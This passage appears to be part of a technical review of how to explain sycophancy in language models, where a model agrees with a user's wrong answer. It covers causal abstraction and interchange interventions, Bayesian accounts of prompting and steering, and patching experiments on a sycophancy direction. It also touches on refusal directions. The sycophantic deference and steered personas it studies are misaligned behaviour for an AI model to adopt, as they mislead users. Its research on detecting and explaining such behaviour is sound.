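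In the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not. The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0), the second is (0, 1, 0, 1), and y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so C is 0, which is correct. When the network runs on (0, 1, 0, 0), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. Copying these two values into the run on (1, 1, 1, 0) changes the first hidden layer to (0, 1, 1, 0) and the second to (0, 0, 1, 1). The weighted sum is then −1.98, so y is 0 and C is 1. The same step in the circuit sets B₁ to 0, and because B₂ is already 0, C becomes 1 there too.

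An interchange intervention copies values from one run of the network, the source, into another, the base. The operation is the same as patching, but here the researcher has an algorithm that predicts the result of every swap.

A wrong assignment of units fails the test. If we had claimed that h₁ alone forms B₁, the swap would replace a 0 with a 0 and leave y at 0.01, but the circuit would still predict that C becomes 1.

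Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the pairs puzzle from examples. Researchers could not find B₁ and B₂ in groups of individual units, but they found both after rotating the space of activations, which means describing each activation by its coordinates along a new set of directions. Geiger and colleagues call such a change of description a translation. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a suitable translation of the network. A variable can therefore be spread over thousands of units and need not correspond to a physical part.

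### A stance algorithm for the subtraction

A candidate algorithm for the subtraction example could have three intermediate variables:

- S, the stance, which the instruction sets to "defer" or "correct"
- U, the user's claim, which is 5
- O, the model's own answer, which it computes from the sum and which is 6

The model answers with U if S is "defer" and with O if S is "correct".

A researcher who thinks that the coordinate along some direction v, at one layer and at the last token before the reply, carries S can test this with an interchange intervention. The test is most informative if the source prompt is about a different sum from the base prompt. In the source, for example, the user could claim that 14 − 6 is 9, so that U is 9 and O is 8. The base is still the prompt in which the user says that 18 − 12 is 5.

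| Instruction in base | Instruction in source | Answer if the coordinate carries the stance | Answer if it carries the source's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Correct | 6 | 8 |
| Correct | Agree | 5 | 9 |
| Agree | Agree | 5 | 9 |
| Correct | Correct | 6 | 8 |

If both runs had used the same sum, an answer of 6 after the swap in the top row would have fitted either hypothesis, that the coordinate carries the stance or that it carries a particular reply. Because the sums differ, an answer of 8 shows that it carries a particular reply. If the model still answers 5, the coordinate does not carry the stance, at least not at that layer and token. If the model answers 7 or writes nonsense, the swap has disturbed something the algorithm does not include.

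Researchers can test the other two variables in the same way. Swapping in the source's U should change the answer to 9 under the agreeing prompt and leave it at 6 under the correcting prompt. Swapping in the source's O should have no effect under the agreeing prompt and change the answer to 8 under the correcting prompt.

These swaps could also distinguish the stance algorithm from the possibility that the instruction to agree interferes with the arithmetic. If the instruction does interfere, changing the stance at a layer after the arithmetic would leave no correct answer to select, so the model could not switch to 6.

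The usual score for such tests is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the four rows of the table occur equally often, even a coordinate with no effect scores 50%, because the swaps in the bottom two rows should not change the answer.

On this view, a direction matters only because it carries a variable in a tested algorithm. The model answered 5 because the instruction set the stance to "defer", and that stance selects the user's claim. One model represents the stance along the direction v. Another could represent it along a different direction, and the explanation would be the same. If a persona vector makes a model more agreeable when researchers steer with it but fails the swaps in the table, it does not carry the stance.

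### Matching any network to any algorithm

The value of the test depends on how the translations are limited. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a second circuit, which computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs. The circuit also compares the first pair and stores the result in a variable D₁, which nothing else uses. We can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ equals the final answer. Under these definitions, the one-step circuit implements the two-step algorithm perfectly. But "setting B₁ to 0" involves rewriting the rule for the final answer, because D₁ has no influence on it.

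Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this trick works very generally. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
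- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the network implements every algorithm that solves the task if translations can be as complicated as we like. Each activation contains enough information to identify the input, so a complicated enough translation can look up the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm requires and, after a swap, choose an activation that leads to the predicted output. The same model would therefore implement an algorithm that finds 18 − 12 by adding the two numbers and then subtracting 12 twice, even if only the translation computes the sum.

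The assumptions are fairly realistic. The paper shows that untrained transformers almost surely satisfy the second one if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations for a small network that had learned the pairs puzzle. Non-linear translations matched the two-step algorithm nearly perfectly in every layer. Rotations matched it well in the early layers but much worse in the third, so a researcher who tried only rotations might have concluded that the network had already used the results of its comparisons by then. The most flexible translations reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even in untrained networks with random weights.

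The language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Of the four sizes of Pythia model tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear translations matched the algorithm to all four, and reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear translation with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

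These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They also show the problem with unrestricted translations, since a model that cannot do the task has no method for doing it. If any translation is allowed, almost nothing can fail the test. Researchers can allow only linear translations instead, but they may then miss variables that the network encodes in some other way. There is no agreed limit between these two options.

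### Spurious matches with linear maps

Restricting the search to linear maps does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that records something about the input and another that affects the output.

Two-number activations show how this could happen with the stance. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) under the agreeing prompt and (−2, 0) under the correcting one. Later layers ignore the first number. They favour the user's claim if the second number is positive and the model's own answer if it is negative, and when it is zero, as it is in both natural runs, the instruction affects the answer by some other route. A researcher now patches the coordinate along v = (1, 1)/√2. It is √2 under the agreeing prompt and −√2 under the correcting one, so the patched activation is

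(2, 0) − 2√2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −2)

The second number is now negative, and the model switches to its own answer. The reverse swap gives (0, 2) and pushes the model towards the user's claim. The stance algorithm predicts both results, but neither prompt changed the second number in a natural run. The swap used the first number, which records the instruction, to change the second, which controls the answer.

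Sutter and colleagues deliberately looked for an absurd algorithm in Pythia 1B, a small model that handles English agreement competently. In this algorithm, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Pythia 1B does not write this way, but using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a feature that encoded the subject's gender and, when swapped, controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. This worked on test sentences not used to fit the map.

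Their other main case is more worrying, because a researcher might believe it. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model has a "carry" variable, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using rotations had not revealed such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but using the slightly more flexible map did. The researchers then removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model did not use the feature, though not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for what researchers remove.

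The geometry was consistent with this. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions of the plane that produced singular and plural verbs. For the carry, the two kinds of prompt were well separated, but both lay in a region where the model's answer did not change. Researchers who study the stance can make the same comparison before they trust a successful swap.

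### Limiting the maps by prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm in their sense through a very contrived translation, but they reply that such a claim may be true and still explain little. Beyond the inputs we have already tested, we almost always want to know what the model will do on new versions of the task or after further training, and a good explanation should help us predict this. For example, if a child uses the two-step method to solve the pairs puzzle with shapes and faces, we can expect the child to solve it with arrows that point up or down. By this reasoning, researchers should prefer translations that continue to work on new kinds of input.

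Some evidence supports this view. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low, as we would expect if it worked by looking up inputs it had already seen. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models would perform on unfamiliar versions of a task.

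But the reply is not sufficient. Testing on new examples of the same kind is too easy, since the translations for untrained networks also passed that test. A harder test would still let some spurious features through. Suppose a model records the gender of any noun along one direction, and the number of any verb depends on another. A map that joins the two directions should work on new sentences too. We can tell that the gender algorithm is spurious because it makes false predictions about natural runs. The carry and stance algorithms make the right predictions there, so researchers also have to check that the model uses the feature they found when nobody intervenes. They should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search succeeds there too, its success probably comes from the translation rather than from anything the model learned.

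### Tests on systems with known explanations

These methods are hard to judge on language models because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* by simulating ten systems whose high-level explanations are known, including a gas, predators and their prey, an early microprocessor and a transformer built to sort numbers. They paired correct explanations with deliberately broken ones and compared more than thirty measures for telling them apart. Measures based on interventions did best. Measures of how well an explanation fits the system's ordinary behaviour, or of how much information its variables carry, could not reliably detect the broken ones.

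They also built six pairs of small models to expose particular failures. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the six. In one pair that it missed, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the false explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3. If we copy m from a run with x = 3 in each, m is 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation, but z is 9 in both, so comparing only the outputs doesn't reveal the error. Setting m to 6 in both does, because z is then 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation. This failure may matter less for neural networks, where the scale of an internal variable is usually a matter of convention.

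It also missed a failure that is a bigger concern for the stance algorithm. In the false explanation, x affects y only through m, and two other variables, a and b, do nothing. In fact, y also switches on whenever a and b differ. They never differ in ordinary runs, so researchers can discover this second route only by changing the supposedly irrelevant variables.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that does so, the causal abstraction error. It averages the disagreement between system and explanation over many interventions, including some that change several variables at once and some that disturb variables the explanation leaves out. It detected all six failures, but missed two when the omitted variables were not disturbed. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but rare errors need more. If an explanation is wrong in 1% of cases, the chance that n random tests all miss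 the error is 0.99ⁿ, so a 95% chance of finding it requires about 300 tests.

The new measure does not resolve the dilemma. It evaluates an explanation together with a given translation, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a contrived enough translation could still pass. They built their translations by hand, but researchers studying a language model have to search for one. Only two of the paper's main systems had any omitted variables to disturb.

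The stance algorithm omits almost every variable in a language model, and replacing them with random noise would ruin the reply whether or not the algorithm is correct. A fairer test is to replace the rest of the activation with values from a prompt that has the same stance, claim and sum in different words. If the algorithm is correct, the answer should not change.

### Accepting the stance algorithm

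Researchers who hold this view should state the algorithm before they look for its variables, and use only simple translations. They could fit the translation on subtractions with a few wordings of the instruction, then test it on other wordings and on other subjects, such as capital cities. The results should match the algorithm's predictions for all four rows of the table, and for swaps of the claim, the model's own answer, and several variables at once. The same search should fail on an untrained copy of the network.

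Researchers should also show that the variable carrying the stance differs between the agreeing and correcting prompts without any intervention, and that removing this difference reduces the instruction's effect. If a rival algorithm passes every test equally well, they should not choose between the two until they find a swap for which the algorithms give different predictions.

This evidence would be enough even if nobody knew which attention heads set the stance. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter relation between algorithm and network, in which each rule of the algorithm, and not just the result of each intervention, corresponds to a particular arrangement of the network's components. To show that the stance algorithm meets this standard, researchers would have to identify the computation that selects between the two answers.

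The algorithm should also explain the model's mistakes. Geiger and colleagues adopt the common philosophical requirement that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Suppose the model sometimes answers 5 under the correcting prompt. If the stance algorithm is right, in those runs either the stance variable has the value "defer" despite the instruction, or the model's own answer is 5 because it got the subtraction wrong. Researchers can predict which runs will go wrong by reading both variables before the model replies.

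## The view that the effect is explained by what the model infers from the prompt

In the stance algorithm, an instruction switches the stance to either "defer" or "correct". Other prompts change a model's behaviour by degrees. For example, a prompt might contain no instruction, only earlier exchanges in which an assistant accepted users' wrong sums. One such exchange may hardly affect the model's next answer, while a hundred may affect it a lot. A Bayesian would say that the exchanges are evidence about what kind of assistant the model is supposed to be, and that the model answers 5 because of what it infers from them.

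*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea as an equation that covers both prompting and steering. In this account, examples in a prompt supply evidence for a latent concept, a hypothesis about what produced the text, such as a persona. Steering changes the concept's prior odds, meaning its odds before any evidence.

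### Prior odds and evidence

Let c be the hypothesis that the assistant defers to users, c′ the hypothesis that it doesn't, and x the examples in the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the probability of c given x is p(x | c) p(c) / p(x), and the same formula holds for c′. Dividing one by the other removes p(x), and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

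The left side is the log-odds of c after the examples. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, b, which is negative if the model initially gives c′ a higher probability than c. The last term is the evidence, which is positive if the examples are more likely to come from a deferential assistant than from any other.

If every example counted equally, N examples would provide N times as much evidence as one. Earlier studies had found that language models gain less from each additional example, so Bigelow and colleagues set the evidence to γN^s, with s below 1. Their account is Bayesian in form, but it doesn't treat the model as an ideal reasoner, because this adjustment comes from measurements rather than Bayes' rule.

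For steering, they assume that the log-odds depend linearly on the activation h, as w · h plus a constant. Adding α times a direction v then gives

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The increase, α(w · v), is the same whatever the prompt. Writing k for w · v and L for the log-odds, the full equation is

L = b + kα + γN^s

and the model gives the answer that fits the concept with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−L)

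Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior because it adds the same amount for every prompt. But the equation is also consistent with treating steering as evidence. Its terms are added together, so a shift of +2 from steering has the same effect as a fixed +2 of evidence, which an instruction placed before the examples might supply.

### Why behaviour follows an S-shaped curve

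Suppose the prior log-odds are −4 and the evidence is half the square root of the number of examples. The two hypotheses are equally likely when −4 + 0.5√N = 0, which means √N = 8 and N = 64. If steering adds 2, the condition becomes −2 + 0.5√N = 0, and 16 examples are enough. In general, the even point is

N* = [−(b + kα) / γ]^(1/s)

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds with steering | Probability with steering |
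|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 144 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| 256 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

From one row to the next, √N rises by 4 and the log-odds by 2, but the unsteered probability rises by about 10, 38, 38 and then 10 percentage points. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the same amount of evidence changes them less when they are near either limit. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against √N, or against N on a logarithmic scale.

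The effect of steering varies for the same reason. Here it adds 10 points with no examples, 38 with 64 examples and less than 2 with 256. A researcher who tested only one prompt could conclude that the direction was powerful or nearly useless. Near the even point, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can change the model's usual answer. Bigelow and colleagues think such sudden changes matter for safety.

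### Tests on personas and relabelled sentiment

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas that language models rarely adopt by default. Three had unpleasant character traits, and two held bleak views about morality or the meaning of life. Each yes-or-no question asked the model whether it would say a certain statement. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to say yes could not produce the effect. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 example answers, all consistent with the persona.

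Bigelow and colleagues varied both the number of examples and the strength of steering. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 prompts, which gave 725 averages per persona. They then fitted the equation's four constants (b, k, γ and s) with up to three neighbouring steering strengths left out, and predicted the averages at those strengths. Predictions and results correlated at 0.98 on average across the five personas. Predicted and observed even points correlated at 0.97.

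They repeated the test on other models and tasks. In the sentiment task, the model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt had their labels swapped according to a fixed rule.

| Test | Correlation on left-out steering strengths |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 |
| Personas that models adopt readily | 0.87 |
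| Relabelled sentiment | 0.96 |

Llama 3.1 70B took on the personas after only a few examples, whereas the sentiment task needed many more examples than the personas did.

Four constants summarise 725 averages impressively well, but the test was easier than the correlations make it seem. The researchers fitted new constants for each persona and model, using data that included every number of examples. Most of the predictions therefore filled gaps between steering strengths already used in the fit. A harder test would estimate the effect of steering from prompts without examples, estimate the effect of examples from unsteered runs, and then predict the results of combining the two.

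Conflicting examples would be another good test, because every example in the persona prompts favoured the persona. The equation's derivation implies that opposing examples partly cancel. With the constants from the constructed case, 48 examples of deference would give a probability of 37%. Adding 16 examples of correction would leave a net 32 out of 64, so the evidence would be 0.5 × 32/√64 = 2 and the probability would fall to 12%.

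The equation also fails when steering is too strong. Bigelow and colleagues found that at extreme strengths the probability of the persona's answer returned towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt, although the equation predicts near certainty. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength. The equation may fail under strong steering because the log-odds are linear in the activations only over a limited range. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that, in a toy task, a model's inferences about two parameters of its data lay on smooth but curved surfaces, which a large steering step in a straight line would leave.

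### What two options leave out

The equation allows only two hypotheses, so evidence against one is evidence for the other. This fits the sentiment task, which had three labels but only two hypotheses, the usual labels and the swapped ones. Real prompts leave more possibilities open. Agreeable replies in a prompt might come from a deferential assistant, a polite one, or a comedy sketch about a bad tutor.

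In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rate a story after each sentence, from 0 to 10, on six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear. Linear probes on activations from the story alone predicted the ratings, and steering shifted them. The experiment extends the idea of updating beyond yes-or-no choices, but it does not test Bayes' rule directly, because a happiness rating of 7 is not a probability of 70%.

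Even a perfect fit for the subtraction would not show what the model is inferring. Shapira and colleagues suggested that a model may give a user's claim too much weight as evidence about the facts. It would then be inferring the value of 18 − 12, rather than the assistant's role as in the persona account. Examples in which an assistant defers to users about spelling could distinguish these accounts. They should make the answer 5 more likely if the model is inferring a role, but should have little effect if it is judging whether this user can subtract.

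Averages can also hide differences between prompts. An average of 50% at 64 examples could mean about 50% for every prompt, or about 100% for half of the prompts and 0% for the other half. The equation fits both cases equally well, but they need different explanations of what happens in a single run.

### Marr's levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to place such an account. He argued that we can understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers what physically carries out those steps. A cash register, for example, computes sums because addition suits the way shops combine prices. It may represent the prices in decimal or binary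 digits, and it may use metal wheels or electronic circuits.

The Bayesian account belongs mainly at the computational level. It describes the model as combining prior odds with evidence, and it explains why this would be useful. A model that has to continue all kinds of text will predict better if it infers which kind it has been given. Frances Egan argues in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017) that we can explain a capacity by identifying the mathematical function a system computes and showing how computing it amounts to exercising that capacity, even if nobody knows how the hardware does it.

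The equation does not specify which algorithm the model uses. A model could keep a running total of the log-odds and update it after each example, or it could gather information from all the examples at once when it reaches the question. Either method could reach even odds at 64 examples. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how models carry out the inference.

### A sketch or a full explanation

Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini would call the Bayesian account unfinished. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), they argue that functional analyses of the kind Cummins favours are mechanism sketches, which become full mechanistic explanations when the missing structure is filled in. Piccinini calls these analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations" in his summary, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*. On this view, "the model adds evidence to its prior odds" describes activities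 but omits the parts that perform them.

*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver defend a claim about what functional analyses are by appealing to what they should be. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, argues that psychological explanations can have force even when nothing is known about the underlying neurology.

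Weiskopf develops the opposing case further in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, using examples such as ALCOVE, a model of how people sort objects into categories. ALCOVE compares a new object with remembered ones, and "attentional gates" control how much each feature, such as colour, counts. A gate may not correspond to any place in the brain, but gates have stable effects, several kinds of experiment can detect them, and experimenters can manipulate them, for instance by rewarding people for sorting by colour. Weiskopf concludes that gates meet Craver's own standards for real parts. Prior odds might likewise be a real feature of a language model even if no single layer or neuron held them.

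Povich, in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, replies that ALCOVE and Weiskopf's other examples are mechanism sketches. He draws on model-based brain imaging, in which researchers fit a model to people's behaviour, then look for brain activity that varies with the model's internal quantities.

The answer may depend on what is being explained. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends Piccinini and Craver's argument for explanations of single events taken as a whole, but concedes that it fails for some explanations of why one thing happened rather than another. For example, in a 1969 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorised a list of numbers and then said whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list every time, because stopping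 at a match would have made "yes" faster. This explains why the times were equal rather than different, without identifying what in the brain does the checking.

Prompting effects are contrasts too. If the model does combine odds with evidence, then the fact that the prompt contained 64 examples of deference instead of 16 is a good explanation of why the model answered 5 half the time instead of 12% of the time. But the equation's fit to behaviour does not show that the model does this. Once s is fixed, the equation is an ordinary logistic regression, which a statistician could have fitted to the same data without assuming anything about beliefs. Without evidence from inside the model, Weiskopf would have little more reason than Craver to regard the equation as an explanation.

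### Looking for the odds inside a model

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) set out four increasingly strict requirements for a Bayesian model: it must act as Bayes' rule prescribes, represent the right beliefs, use them in its choices, and turn them into choices in the right way. They studied two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommended flights over five rounds and were shown after each round which flight the user preferred. One was fine-tuned on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and the other on the users' actual choices.

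The Bayes-trained version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other. Probes could read beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both. To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers mixed in average activations associated with a particular preference, such as one for cheap flights. They scored whether each recommendation changed when the new belief implied a change and stayed the same when it didn't. The Bayes-trained version scored 77%, and the other scored 52%, close to chance. The edit had to cover many tokens and eight layers, and editing a single position in one layer had no effect. This supports Weiskopf's point that a functional quantity need not have a precise location. But both models were specially trained for the task, so the results do not show that ordinary models use beliefs this way.

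In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models without further training. Their prompts were long strings of letters from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and produce letters with probabilities that depend on the state. Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires working out how likely each hidden state is. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations, explaining 83% to 99% of their variance at the best layer, while probes trained on shuffled probabilities explained almost none. When the researchers altered the activations to represent different probabilities, the models' predictions shifted accordingly.

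This is strong evidence that ordinary models can represent what they infer from a prompt. However, the probabilities of the hidden states also determine those of the next letter, and Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions may have worked by changing only the next-letter probabilities. Similarly, a coordinate that appears to represent the log-odds of a persona could instead represent the answer the model is about to give. The persona questions can help distinguish these possibilities, because "yes" fits the persona for only half the statements. A coordinate that represents the log-odds should be equally high for both halves, whereas one that represents the answer should differ between them.

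In the constructed case, such a coordinate should correspond to log-odds of −4, −2, 0 and 2 after 0, 16, 64 and 144 examples. After the steered layer, its value should be the same with 16 examples and steering as with 64 examples and no steering. Copying it from an unsteered run with 144 examples into an unsteered run with 16 should raise the probability of the persona's answer from 12% to 88%. Interchange interventions could test such predictions for many pairs of runs.

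To show that the model updates the odds as it reads, researchers would have to intervene partway through the prompt. Suppose they raise the log-odds from −2 to 0 after the sixteenth example and let the model read 48 more examples. If the model keeps a running total, its log-odds should end at 2 instead of 0, and it should give the persona's answer 88% of the time instead of 50%. If the model gathers the evidence only when it reaches the question, the intervention should make little difference.

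Tsvilodub and colleagues explored the same distinction by blocking some of the attention between tokens in their Bayes-trained model. Its agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84% to 56% when they left only the attention needed for step-by-step updating, and to 68% when they left only the attention needed for gathering all the evidence at once. The model seems closer to the second method, but neither attention pattern alone accounts for its performance.

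## Does the prompt act through the direction?

Proponents of all five views can accept that an agreeing prompt raises the sycophancy coordinate, and that steering along the direction makes a model more sycophantic. They first differ over how much it matters whether the prompt changes the answer *by* raising the coordinate. An interventionist needs to know that it does before citing the coordinate as the explanation. A new mechanist would treat that finding as a reason to start looking for parts. A Bayesian doesn't need the finding, because the Bayesian equation doesn't specify which direction a prompt has to act through.

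Prompts that move a coordinate and behaviour together are easy to find. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, prompts that encouraged altruism led to more generous play and a higher coordinate along an altruism vector. Prompts that discouraged altruism gave low altruism scores and a negative coordinate, but so did the same games with no added prompt, so the model may be self-interested by default. The paper also raises the possibility that selfishness and altruism do not lie on one axis inside the model, in which case a prompt for selfishness would have to work through something other than the altruism coordinate.

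Comparing prompts with vectors made from the same words gives a stronger reason for doubt. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering vectors extracted from short texts with the same texts given to four models as system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It measures how much each method changed the models' behaviour in risk-taking tasks and their reports about themselves. Four vectors, all in Qwen, moved behaviour against the intended direction, while no prompt did. If a prompt worked through its vector, the two should push behaviour the same way, unless adding the vector puts the model in a state that the prompt never produces.

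### Replacing the sycophancy coordinate

In September 2026, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured how much of an instruction's effect passes through a sycophancy coordinate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 64 questions, each with an instruction to be sycophantic and a matching instruction not to be. For every question they also had two stored answers, one sycophantic and one normal. They fed both answers to the model under each instruction and computed

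M = average log-probability per token of the sycophantic answer − the same average for the normal answer

A higher M means a stronger preference for the sycophantic answer. M was 0.2508 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.1460 under the opposite one, so the instruction's total effect was 0.3968. This means a typical token of the sycophantic answer was about 1.3 times as probable as a typical token of the normal answer under the sycophantic instruction, and about 0.86 times as probable under the opposite one.

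They then ran the model under the sycophantic instruction and replaced the component of its activations along the persona vector with the value from the matching run under the opposite instruction. They did this at layer 20, on the answer tokens, using a persona vector computed from other questions. The values of M in the three middle rows of the table follow from the shares they published.

| Replaced at layer 20 | M | Effect removed |
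|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.251 | 0% |
| The coordinate only | 0.133 | 29.73% |
| Everything except the coordinate | 0.058 | 48.51% |
| The complete state | −0.070 | 80.80% |
| Opposite instruction, nothing replaced | −0.146 | 100% |

Each activation in this model has 3,584 numbers, so 30% of the effect is a large share for a single coordinate. But most of the effect remains without that coordinate, and replacing the rest of the activation removes considerably more.

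Adding the three shares would count the same changes twice, because replacing the complete state includes both of the other replacements. Even the two partial shares need not add up to the complete one, because the effect of the coordinate can depend on the rest of the state. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(z + u − 5), where z is the coordinate and u comes from the rest of the state. If z and u are both 4 under the sycophantic instruction and both 0 under the other, the neuron outputs 3 in the first run and 0 in the second. Replacing z, u, or both with their values from the second run lowers the output to 0, so each of the three replacements removes 100% of the difference.

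Interactions of this kind were small here. The two partial shares add up to 78.24%, which is 2.56 points short of the 80.80% for the complete replacement. Replacing the coordinate after the rest of the state adds 80.80 − 48.51 = 32.29%, so its share is about 30% whichever part the researchers replace first.

### Where the missing fifth went

Replacing the complete state left 19.20% of the instruction's effect in place. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu do not explain why, but their design leaves few possibilities. Both runs used the same answer, and the replacement made the layer 20 activations at the answer's tokens the same too. At those tokens, the later layers could get other information only through attention to the prompt. The prompt's activations still came from the sycophantic run, so they could still carry information about the instruction, either at its own tokens or at those of the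 question that followed it.

The first word of the answer probably adds to the leak, because a model predicts it at the last token of the prompt, before there are any answer tokens to replace.

About 81% of the instruction's effect passed through the layer and tokens that the researchers changed. Replacing the coordinate there removed about 30% of the total effect, which is 37% of that portion (29.73/80.80). The coordinate kept its sycophantic values in the rest of the prompt, where later layers could still attend to it, so replacing it there too might remove more of the effect. To test this, researchers could extend the replacement to the words of the question, which are the same in both runs, and stop later layers from attending to the instruction itself. If the remaining sycophantic values explain why the first replacement removed only 30%, the complete replacement should remove close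 to 100%.

### Steering with the same direction

Steering along the same direction had a far larger effect than replacing the coordinate. On 64 questions, steering lowered sycophancy from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, as scored by another language model. The opposite instruction lowered it to about 23, so steering produced roughly 72% of the reduction that changing the instruction did. From this result alone, one could reasonably infer that the instruction worked mostly through the direction.

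The contrast arises partly because one test scored answers the model wrote freely and the other compared the probabilities of stored answers. The interventions also differed. The replacement changed the coordinate at each answer token by exactly the amount that separated the two instructions there. Steering added a vector at every token of the prompt, at the prediction of the first word and at every word after that. The researchers had already checked that this vector could change behaviour.

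Another test by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu suggests that it matters a great deal where they apply the push. On 300 questions, they moved the layer-20 coordinate by twice the gap between the instructions, but only after the model had predicted its first word. This closed 21.0% of the gap in judged sycophancy. Moving the coordinate along their other sycophancy direction, at layer 15 and across the whole prompt, closed 54.5%, again using twice the gap between the instructions. Making both changes closed 74.9%.

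The two interventions differ in direction and layer as well as timing, so the comparison can't show that timing alone makes the difference. But it counts against the idea that one or two directions account for the whole effect. Even when the researchers moved both coordinates twice as far as the instructions do, they closed less than a quarter of the gap.

### The history of the refusal direction

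Much of the interest in single directions comes from research on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction that they argue mediated the model's refusals of harmful requests.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities and refusals of requests that leave out necessary details. The directions differed, though those for safety-related refusals were more like each other than like the rest. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This may be because the different kinds of refusal shared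 a core of sparse autoencoder features, while their other features affected the style of the refusal.

If several directions have the same effect in steering, we can't use that effect to determine which of them a prompt acts through. This problem also arises outside refusal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for vectors extracted with seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but had similar average effects, and for every type the effects varied widely between test questions.

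### Restoring the refusal coordinate

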